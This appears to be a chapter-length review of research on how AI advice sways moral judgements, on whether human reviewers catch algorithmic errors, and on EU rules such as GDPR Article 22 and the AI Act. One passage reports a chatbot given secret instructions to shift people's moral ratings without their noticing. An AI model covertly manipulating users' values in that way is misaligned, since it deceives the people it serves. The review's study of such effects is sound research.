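Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, who also ran the friend-or-stranger experiments, asked it several times whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. It gave arguments sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023) describes how they then showed one of these answers to each of 1,851 US residents and asked them to judge a version of the trolley problem. In the "switch"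 version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger into its path.

ChatGPT's answer influenced participants' judgements of both versions. In the bridge version, 63% approved of pushing the stranger after ChatGPT had argued for it, and 25% after it had argued against it. When the researchers attributed the same answers to "a moral advisor", the figures were 72% and 17%.

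Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. But the judgements they said they would have made still depended on which advice they had read. They seem to have adopted ChatGPT's position and believed it had been theirs all along. Only 67% thought the other participants would have made the same judgement without advice.

Two features of the design make the effect look larger than it might be in practice. The researchers analysed only the 767 people who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was, which excluded many who had paid little attention to it. Nobody judged the dilemma without advice, so the gap between 63% and 25% combines the effects of two opposite recommendations.

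Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, added the missing comparison group, 111 people in Japan who got no advice. About half of them approved of diverting the trolley, and 22.5% approved of pushing the stranger. Another 1,814 people each got advice written by ChatGPT on one of four questions, two of them about the trolley. Ikeda told some of them that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from an expert. The advice shifted judgements about diverting the trolley by similar amounts under both labels, but had no detectable effect on judgements about pushing the stranger under either label.

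Ikeda argues that advice has less effect on decisions that rest on strong negative emotions, such as the horror of pushing someone to his death. That would fit the Japanese results, but it doesn't explain why Americans changed their minds so readily about the same act. Ikeda also found that people who tend to worry about making wrong decisions were easier to influence, however the advice was labeled, while how much people trusted AI made no difference.

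### Do the machine's reasons matter?

Someone who changes her mind because she has read a good argument isn't deferring to its source. To separate the two, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, took two of ChatGPT's answers about the trolley and deleted the arguments from some copies, leaving only the recommendation. These are the shares of 1,269 Americans who then approved of pushing the stranger:

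| Adviser | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| "Moral advisor", with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| "Moral advisor", without reasons | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% |

Giving reasons made no detectable difference for either adviser. This is the clearest evidence of deference in these experiments, because half the participants received only a verdict. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people accept almost any advice as a way out of a painful dilemma, then persuade themselves that it was sensible. Their data fit this explanation, but to test it they would have had to compare painful choices with easy ones.

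A Russian experiment got the opposite result. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted Solomon Asch's studies, in which people go along with a group that gives obviously wrong answers. The 165 participants faced 18 trolley-type dilemmas. On 12 of these, all but a control group first heard an answer that most people would reject. One group heard it from six actors posing as fellow participants on a video call, and another from a synthetic voice that they believed was an AI. For the last group, the voice added a sentence or two of moral reasoning.

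The AI that gave reasons had much more influence than the one that didn't, with a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which is usually considered large. Its influence was statistically indistinguishable from that of the six actors. The size of the effect deserves some caution because the paper's description of the measure is confusing. The reference answers come from the control group, which heard no advice, yet closeness to them is counted as conformity when it would normally suggest independence.

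The two experiments' results may differ because participants saw different amounts of the machine's judgement. Each American read one recommendation, while the Russians heard the machine take the unpopular side repeatedly. It may have seemed broken to those who heard no reasons. In interviews, some of them said it had not finished its training, while people who had heard its reasons described it as well informed about ethics. This explanation is a guess, because neither team varied the number of dilemmas.

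### When people have already made up their minds

In the trolley experiments with ChatGPT, people received the advice before they had given any judgement. A hospital board member will often have a view of the winter plans before she sees a program's ranking, and people tend to stick to views they already hold. Earlier research on advice, mostly on factual questions, found that people move only 20 to 30% of the way from their own answer to the adviser's.

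People can still change their moral views after a first judgement. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), younger and older adults judged trolley dilemmas, then read a language model's argument for the other side. More than 30% reversed their judgement completely, with no difference between the switch and bridge versions. The paper contrasts this with the 20 to 30% from earlier research, but that earlier figure measures how far a typical person moved, not the share of people who switched sides.

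Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested a chatbot instructed to persuade people. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a scale from 1 to 9. They then discussed four of the cases with one chatbot and four with another. The first chatbot had secret instructions to push high ratings down and low ratings up, while the second avoided moral topics.

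| Average rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot avoided moral topics | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The shifts lasted two weeks. The team suggests that the shifts grew over that time, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those just after the conversation. People's views on how severely to punish the acts changed much less consistently.

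Some of the change in ratings could have happened without persuasion, because people who give an extreme rating once tend to give a milder one the next time. The neutral conversations are a weak check on this, since ratings for those cases began near the middle of the scale. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out. They also conclude that participants didn't notice the manipulation, because participants rated both chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. That is weak evidence, since someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for a position and still like it.

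None of these experiments compared people who received advice before making their first judgement with people who received the same advice afterwards. It is therefore only a guess that a board would be less suggestible if it recorded its views before seeing the advice.

### People who say they don't want the advice

Other research finds that people dislike the idea of a machine making moral choices. Bigman and Gray showed in 2018 that people prefer humans to make these choices, and *Reducing Kidney Discard With Artificial Intelligence Decision Support*, a review from transplant medicine, adds that they may not want AI involved even as an adviser. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another saw the robot's advice as useful for intelligence but not for deciding what to do.

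People's trust in a robot's moral advice also depends on what it recommends. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), participants trusted robots less than humans when the advice was to do nothing, with an effect size of about 0.4. When the advice was to act, the researchers found evidence against any difference in overall trust, and participants rated the robots as more capable advisers than the humans.

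People are also less willing to let a machine act for them than to ask it for advice. The 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* turned down every adviser in 12% of choices about whom to consult, but in 38% of choices about whom to let act for them on the same tasks. They refused about as often when the task affected only their own relationships as when it affected strangers, such as job candidates. When the task was drafting replies to friends, participants with the strongest value priorities refused 41% of the time, and those with the weakest refused 16% of the time.

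Participants choosing among three advisers most often picked the one that appealed to their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. It got 40% of the choices, against 31% for the adviser that matched both their values and their likely decision. This suggests that participants weren't simply looking for an adviser who agreed with them. However, the researchers inferred each person's likely decision from a questionnaire, so some people may have agreed with the supposedly opposite advice.

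People are more willing to let a machine enforce a moral rule than make one. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies. In the first four, people read about a company that had either an AI or a human executive checking that it met ethical standards, and they rated the company higher when it used the AI. In one study, 259 people rated their intention to buy the company's shoes at 4.9 out of 7 with the AI and 4.5 with the executive. For a bank, the gap was one point.

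In the fifth study, 302 people used a slider to say whether a human or an AI would produce more ethical results, with 100 meaning entirely the AI. The average was 47 when the job was to enforce rules the company had already accepted, and 34 when it was to decide what the rules should be. Both averages lean towards the human, so in this direct comparison people were less averse to an AI enforcing rules than to one setting them, but they still didn't prefer it to a human.

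Nyilasy and colleagues think people trust an AI to enforce rules because it has nothing to gain by bending them. In the bank study, participants suspected the AI less than a human of having a hidden motive. In another study, the researchers told some people that the checker, whether human or AI, had previously put profit before ethics. If motives explained the AI's advantage, this information should have shrunk it, but the advantage stayed the same size. However, participants still suspected the AI less after hearing this, so the test didn't show whether motives explain the advantage.

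The aversion also doesn't extend to all ethical advice from machines. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4's advice with that of The Ethicist, a New York Times column. The 187 judges, who included lay people, business students, scholars and clergy, rated the two as about equally useful, and 57% preferred the AI's advice when they had to choose.

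### How can people distrust a machine and still follow it?

Researchers who study aversion mostly ask people whom they trust or who should decide, while those who study influence give people a dilemma and an answer, then observe what they do. In 2022, Krügel and colleagues raised the possibility that someone can sincerely prefer a human judge and still find it hard to ignore a machine's recommendation after reading it.

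In their later trolley experiment, the same people showed both attitudes. Those who followed ChatGPT's advice rated its moral authority lower than those who followed the same advice from a "moral advisor" rated the advisor's (2.8 against 3.2 out of 6 when the advice came with reasons). But ChatGPT influenced judgements about as much, and its followers rated the advice as more plausible.

People's accounts of their own independence are hard to take at face value. In the military study, nobody with the robot adviser reported following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. They may well have reached that view by themselves, but most of the people whom ChatGPT influenced also believed they would have judged the same way without it.

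A more disturbing military example involves factual judgment as much as moral judgment. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), people in a simulation decided whether targets were enemies or civilians, and whether to kill them. When a robot disagreed at random, people reversed their decisions. But they were uncertain what they had seen, and it is more reasonable to accept a second opinion about that than about whether killing is justified.

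### What happens in a committee?

There is little evidence about groups, and none of these experiments gave a real committee a machine's moral recommendation to discuss. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on teams of people and AI, reports that people accept an AI's advice more readily when it follows ethical principles. This helps explain when a team will accept advice, but not whether the team's discussion strengthens or weakens the effect of that advice.

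A rough calculation shows how voting alone could change the effect of a program's recommendation. Suppose each of nine board members has a 43% chance of favouring the transfer of patients to another hospital, and reading the recommendation raises this to 57%. This is a 14-point shift, as with the algorithm in the first friend-or-stranger experiment. If all nine read the recommendation and vote independently, the chance of a majority in favour rises from 33% to 67%. If only one member reads it, the chance rises by less than 4 points. If all nine read it but each started at 20%, a shift to 34% would raise the chance of a majority from 2% to 16%.

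A shared recommendation can therefore have a much larger effect on a closely divided board than on any of its members. In a real meeting, one member might spot a flaw in the ranking and persuade the rest, or the first few speakers might endorse the ranking and make others reluctant to object.

In the Russian experiment, participants answered aloud, then wrote an answer on a private form. Among those who had listened to the six actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with under 3% in both groups that had listened to the AI. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the actors mostly produced outward agreement, whereas the AI that gave reasons changed people's minds. If so, a program could convince some members of a committee, and those members could then silence the others. No experiment here has tested that combination.

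### Does the machine take the blame?

Committee members might also follow a program because it protects them from blame. If a transfer goes badly, "the system ranked it first" is easier to tell a family than "I thought it was worth the risk." This is plausible, but the experiments offer little direct evidence for it. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) says that little research has explored how people punish those who follow bad advice from an AI.

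People don't follow such advice only to avoid blame. In the friend-or-stranger experiments, participants read that nobody would ever learn whether they had followed the algorithm, so they couldn't use it to deflect criticism from others. They followed it anyway, perhaps because it eased their consciences.

Money can also keep people from correcting a machine. In *Algorithms as partners in crime* (2023), by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, people who could correct a machine's bad decisions took advantage of them instead. When the person decided first, it made little difference whether a machine or another human could correct them. A manager who gains from an unfair ranking may likewise let it stand and feel that the unfairness wasn't her doing, although greed alone would lead her to do the same.

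### Does relying on advice weaken moral skill?

Landes and colleagues' comparison with GPS users suggests that people might defer to a machine's moral advice. Teng and colleagues warn more broadly that if users keep accepting a chatbot's answers as good enough, control over what people believe will gradually pass from people to models, and everyone's reasoning may become more alike.

Their experiment doesn't measure any of this. It shows that a chatbot can change somebody's opinion of an act for two weeks, but a person can change her opinion and still reason about morality as well as before, or better. The other experiments here have the same limit, since most lasted a single session and recorded verdicts or preferences.

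To measure a loss of skill in moral judgement, researchers would have to follow regular users and similar non-users for months, then take the program away and ask both groups to judge unfamiliar cases. They would have to score how well people explain their judgements and apply them to new cases, because agreement with an official answer would only show which views people hold. Researchers would need the same kind of test to find out whether a program that asks good questions improves people's moral judgement, as some hope.

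## Does a human with the last word correct the errors?

The usual safeguard against a faulty program is to give a person the final decision. This works only if that person can tell the program's mistakes from its good answers. Researchers have tested this mainly with programs that predict facts, such as whether a child is in danger, so the results apply only indirectly to moral rankings.

Reviewers can make two kinds of error typical of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated output and discount evidence against it. Suppose a hospital uses a program to flag patients who are too ill for a two-hour transfer. Acting on wrong output is an error of commission. The staff make one if the program flags a man by mistake and they keep him back, although his notes show that he could travel. Missing a problem because the program didn't point it out is an error of omission. The staff make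 one if the program fails to flag a woman who is struggling to breathe and they send her.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises the evidence. Users of older automated systems made both kinds of error in aviation and monitoring, and people who use AI for medical diagnosis and other decisions also show automation bias. In one experiment, 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they thought well of AI. A hospital that makes staff fill in a form every time they override a suggestion, but not when they accept one, should therefore expect them to leave more mistakes uncorrected.

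Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to catch errors. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after they started using it. This is only one study, but a doctor who is worse at finding tumours is also worse at noticing when the program misses one.

### Screeners who saw the wrong scores

Some of the best evidence in favour of human reviewers comes from a software fault. From August 2016, workers at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, saw a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to investigate a call. The program marked the riskiest cases as "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. But some of the database queries behind the score wrongly returned zeros, so the score was sometimes too high or too low.

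De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers investigated 66% of the cases the program marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. They did much better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Their suspicions were usually sound. More than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

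The workers did not follow the program blindly. They avoided many errors of omission but fewer errors of commission. When the score was too high, they were not clearly less likely to investigate, except at the very top of the scale.

They also had unusually good ways to check the score. They had heard the call, and they could look up the family's records, which still contained the correct history. They had also made these decisions for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired after the program was introduced would do as well.

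### When review makes a good program worse

Across a wider range of tasks, adding a person often lowers accuracy. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

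The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding people made its results worse by 0.54. Two tasks from the same study show the difference:

| Correct answers | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

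Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

A little arithmetic shows how hard the reviewer's job is. Suppose there are two options and a program picks the right one with probability *p*. A reviewer overrides its wrong answers with probability *h* and its right answers with probability *f*. After the review, the probability of a right answer is

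*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*h*

Letting people override a program makes the final answers more accurate than the program's own only if *h* ÷ *f* is greater than *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the program's accuracy, *h* is the chance that people override a wrong answer, and *f* is the chance that they override a right one. For the hotel reviews, *p* was 0.73, so people had to be at least 2.7 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one, and they were not. For a program that is right 90% of the time, the required ratio is 9. For METHAD, which matched its ethicists on 75% of unseen cases, the ratio is 3 if the ethicists were right.

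As a program improves, its reviewer has to become more discerning. Green (2021) points out in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that agencies adopt these programs because they predict better than people do, then ask the same people to check the predictions.

The experiments don't show that a board should hand over its decisions. Most of the comparisons involved choosing from a fixed set of options, and researchers could score the answers. Nobody can measure whether the board or the program is better at moral ranking, so we can't tell which row of the table applies.

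### Overrides that correct bias and overrides that add it

A reviewer's overrides can be more or less fair than the program's decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes examples of both. In Allegheny County, the program alone would have investigated Black children more often than white children, with a gap of 20%, and the workers' decisions narrowed the gap to 9%. In Virginia, judges who saw risk scores were lenient towards young defendants even when the scores were high, which the program could not do.

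In Kentucky, by contrast, judges' overrides widened the racial gap in who stayed in jail before trial. A reform there used risk scores to set a default recommendation for bail, and judges overrode it in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. Green reports that judges in several American jurisdictions often override recommendations to release people.

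It isn't always clear whether judges or programs are more accurate. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that judges release defendants with a 75% risk of crime at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. That suggests a good program could improve on judges' decisions. But in one comparison the review describes, a widely used risk assessment misclassified more people than the judges did and recommended cash bail too readily.

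The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how reviewers' own preferences affect the result. In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. They earned more if the applicants they chose did well. A third worked without a program, another third had a "generic" program that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, and the rest had a "fair" program that used neither. The researchers told participants whether their program could lead them to discriminate.

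In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that participants followed a fair program and a generic one equally often. Participants tended to favour women without a program, showed no gender preference with the fair one, and favoured men with the generic one. The generic program also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce bias about nationality. Participants' own preferences affected their choices about as much with either program as without one, so they did not filter out the program's bias or set aside their own.

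Participants did this while following the programs only loosely. Even when a program rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. A biased program can therefore shift a group's decisions even if the members often disagree with it.

The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants, who wanted clearer guidance on when to override. They put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, concludes that checks by individuals are not enough and recommends that organisations also monitor outcomes.

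The Allegheny workers may have made better overrides partly because they used facts the program had missed, while the professionals in the experiment saw only the applicant details that the program was grading. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kentucky's judges also knew things the score left out. Judges probably worry more about releasing someone who commits a crime, which makes the news, than about jailing someone who wouldn't have committed one.

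### Two trials in real institutions

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar child-protection program in another American county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random selection of the 4,681 reported families in the trial, the team could look at a risk score from 1 to 20, and did so in at least 73% of decisions. The workers were free to ignore the score.

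Children in families with available scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall. Workers also investigated low-scoring Black children less often, which brought their investigation rate closer to that of other low-scoring children, without a detectable rise in harm. That result is less certain because Black children made up only 4% of the sample.

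The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that, because they had the score, they didn't need to search through a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed. The program also improved equity more in larger teams. This is some of the best evidence that a group can discuss a program's output and make better decisions than it would without the program.

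Letting the program decide alone was neither legal nor practical, so the trial does not directly show that people corrected it. Grimon and Mills had to estimate how the program would have done alone, and concluded that the teams with the score probably did better than that, in both accuracy and fairness. Like the workers in Allegheny County, the teams had information that the program lacked.

Lee and colleagues studied university admissions, a choice with no single right answer and so closer to a moral ranking. A selective American university had introduced a program that scored applicants from 1 to 10 by their predicted chance of admission. The researchers built two versions that were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle, admissions officers saw the score from one version, chosen at random.

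Applicants were not meaningfully more likely to get in when the officers saw the higher score instead of the lower one. The officers therefore protected applicants from an arbitrary difference between two programs. But they may have done so by paying little attention to the score, and then they would have ignored a useful score too. The experiment also can't show whether they admitted the right people.

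### Why moral errors are harder to catch

People can usually tell when a program has labelled a dog as a cat. De-Arteaga and colleagues contrast this with forecasts, such as which children are at risk, whose errors people are much less reliable at spotting. Later events can at least show that a forecast was wrong. If a patient dies during a transfer, the hospital board learns that she was too ill to travel. But nothing that happens later will show whether it was fair to move her instead of cancelling someone else's operation.

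A reviewer who dislikes a ranking also has no easy way to tell whether she has found a moral mistake or is expressing a prejudice. When the Allegheny workers doubted a score, the family's records could show whether it was wrong. But if a board member thinks the program gives too little weight to the elderly, and a colleague thinks she gives them too much, no record will show who is right.

Some errors don't show up in any single case. Suppose a program gives slightly too little weight to patients whose families have no car. In each ranking, this might decide only a close call, and a sensible reviewer would approve it. A person who approves rankings one at a time would therefore have trouble seeing the pattern. Someone would have to count the results of hundreds of rankings to find it, much as Stanford could have counted the residents on its vaccine list.

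The program can also change how its reviewers weigh moral considerations. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public made simulated decisions about bail or sentencing. Seeing a risk score led them to give risk more weight. This is a serious problem for the idea that a person will supply whatever the program leaves out. If METHAD's users see ten questions about medical benefit and none about fairness to other patients, they may think less about fairness than they would without the program.

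Some moral errors are obvious. Nearly everyone could see that Oregon's first list was wrong to rank capping a tooth above surgery for an ectopic pregnancy. Many bad recommendations also rest on factual mistakes that anyone who has read the case can correct, such as the language models' advice to override parents who had already agreed to a transfusion. A human reviewer is therefore probably more useful for checking the facts behind a ranking than for checking its weights.

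### Who gets blamed for a missed error?

Green thinks that relying on human reviewers also does harm, because it makes a bad program seem safe. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, in sentencing as long as the judges kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it changes no sentences, and that if it does change them, it needs to be good enough to justify the change.

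The reviewer can also end up with the blame. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false match from a facial recognition program. The companies behind it blamed the officers, as did the police chief, who had said the program was wrong 96% of the time. The officers had certainly been careless, but the chief and the companies, not the officers, had chosen to use the program.

A clinician who signs off on a ranking could be held responsible for missing an error in weights that she didn't choose and may not be able to see. Green proposes that agencies publish a justification for a program and get public approval before adopting it. The justification would include evidence that reviewers can do what the agency expects of them. This would slow adoption, and a public review could miss errors too, but it would put the burden of proof on the people who choose the program.

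### How European law separates advice from decisions

Many laws nevertheless depend on whether a person was involved in a decision. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, is the best-known rule of the first kind. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that another law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly agreed. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their side, contest the result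 and ask for a human to step in.

If the rule is read literally, an organisation could avoid it by having an employee click "approve". To prevent this, European regulators say in their guidance that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and the UK's regulator has said the same of rubber-stamping. Under some of the guidance, if reviewers rarely disagree with the program, that is a sign that the program is really making the decisions. This could push reviewers to override good recommendations to look independent.

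In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if someone else "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter a contract. In the case, a lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. Without the Court's rule, the applicant could be unable to get an explanation from either company, because the lender might not know how the score was calculated and the agency could say that it had decided nothing.

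This separates advising from deciding better than a job title does. If a bank almost always refuses people with a low score, calling the score advice changes nothing for them. The ruling leaves open how strong the score's influence has to be. At some banks, people do a lot of work after the score arrives. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes front-desk staff, risk analysts and outside agencies working alongside the automated models, and argues that real lives are often too complex for the models alone.

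A second ruling, in February 2025, dealt with explanations. A mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. That would be easy to give with JEREMY's formula and hard with a language model. If a company claims that the details are a trade secret, it must show them to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

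### What the AI Act will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that a reviewer can understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The design must also help the reviewer stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include those for hiring, credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits and emergency patient triage.

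Awareness of automation bias may not help much. Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to check the system. Authority seems to matter more, judging by the interviews with human resources and banking professionals, who were reluctant to go against their employers.

These duties don't yet apply. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that came into force on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, Article 22 remains the main European rule on the subject.

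That rule may loosen too. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that a company could use a fully automated decision for a contract even if a person could have made it. The UK has already gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows fully automated decisions in more situations, as long as people can find out about them, respond, get a human to intervene and contest the result. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved, so on paper, having a person rubber-stamp a decision doesn't avoid these safeguards. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as the health records that formulas like the UK's liver score depend on.

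Article 22 protects individuals from decisions about them, so it would probably apply to a program that ranked three patients for a bed without meaningful human review. It probably wouldn't apply if the hospital board asked a program whether to cancel operations or transfer patients, because the program would be comparing plans rather than people. The choice could affect hundreds of patients just as seriously, but none of them could use Article 22 to demand that a human reconsider it.

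## How should a group use the output?

A hospital board that asks a program to rank its winter plans may have no legal duty to let patients challenge the result, so it has to make its own rules for using the ranking. Seven steps would guard against most of the known problems. Researchers have tested versions of some steps, mainly on questions with right answers, but the other steps are supported only by argument.

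| Stage | Step | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Before the ranking | Members record their own judgements | Tested, mostly on factual questions |
| Before the ranking | The group looks for missing options and people | Argued |
| With the ranking | Members see the margin and the result under other weights | Tested only in related forms, with mixed results |
| With the ranking | Members see who loses most, and where people or theories disagree | Argued |
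| Afterwards | Members give reasons in their own words | Argued |
| Afterwards | The group logs agreements as well as departures | Argued |
| Afterwards | The people affected can appeal | Argued |

### Before anyone sees the ranking

Before seeing the system's output, each member writes down which option she prefers, why, and how sure she is. The aim is to avoid anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and adjust it too little. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) includes anchoring in its model of advice only for people who see the AI's recommendation before they judge.

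*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", which are designs that push people to think before they accept an answer. People had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, click to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who immediately saw its suggestion and explanation followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people with a forcing design.

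The forcing designs helped only partly when the AI was wrong. People using them found the right ingredient in 27% of these cases, compared with 8% for people who saw the suggestion at once and 49% for people with no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so deciding first may work no better than a short wait. People rated the forcing designs slightly more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). A board shouldn't choose a design by its popularity, because people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong.

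Deciding first can also make people stubborn. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions on matters such as skin cancer and fake news. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong.

Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI judge separately, and that a second person breaks the tie if they differ. In simulations using the recorded decisions, this was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. It needed the second person in 22 to 49% of cases, depending on the task, and it was less accurate than giving advice when the AI was wrong. A moral committee could also have its members and the program judge separately, but the tie-break would count the program's judgement as a vote,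 which is hard to justify when nobody can show how often the program is right.

The written record should allow "I don't know", because people rarely say it once they can see an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films and supplied AI answers that were usually wrong. In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without AI and 3% when they could consult it. In another, which showed the AI's answer automatically, the figures were 35% and 1%. Paying for correct answers and charging for wrong ones made people only modestly more likely to decline.

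Writing alone may do little to improve the discussion that follows. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three to discuss a policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they knew or only assumed, and how an opponent might reason. Others wrote answers to the same questions, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The chatbot improved discussion quality by 0.31 standard deviations compared with the video and by 0.27 compared with writing.

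The gains are small, and a language model scored the discussions, although the researchers checked a sample by hand. Better discussion also doesn't guarantee a better decision, but the exercise takes only seven minutes.

Next, the group asks what else it could do and who else the choice would affect. This has to come before the ranking, because the program compares only what people enter. The chair might ask each member to name one option and one affected person the group has overlooked, and might also phone somebody who isn't in the room.

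There is little evidence that such prompts work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. People who had to find the plan's hidden assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who answered "what if" questions, but not significantly fewer than people with no prompt. When the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions prompt was associated with less accurate feedback than no prompt. People who got both prompts rated them the most helpful.

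### What should appear beside the ranking?

An explanation written by the program is the obvious thing to add, but it mostly makes people agree more. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people hard factual questions with answers from a language model. These are the shares who submitted the model's answer:

| The model gave | Its answer was right | Its answer was wrong |
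|---|---|---|
| Only an answer | 67% | 78% |
| An answer and an explanation | 78% | 83% |
| An answer and links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| All three | 80% | 77% |

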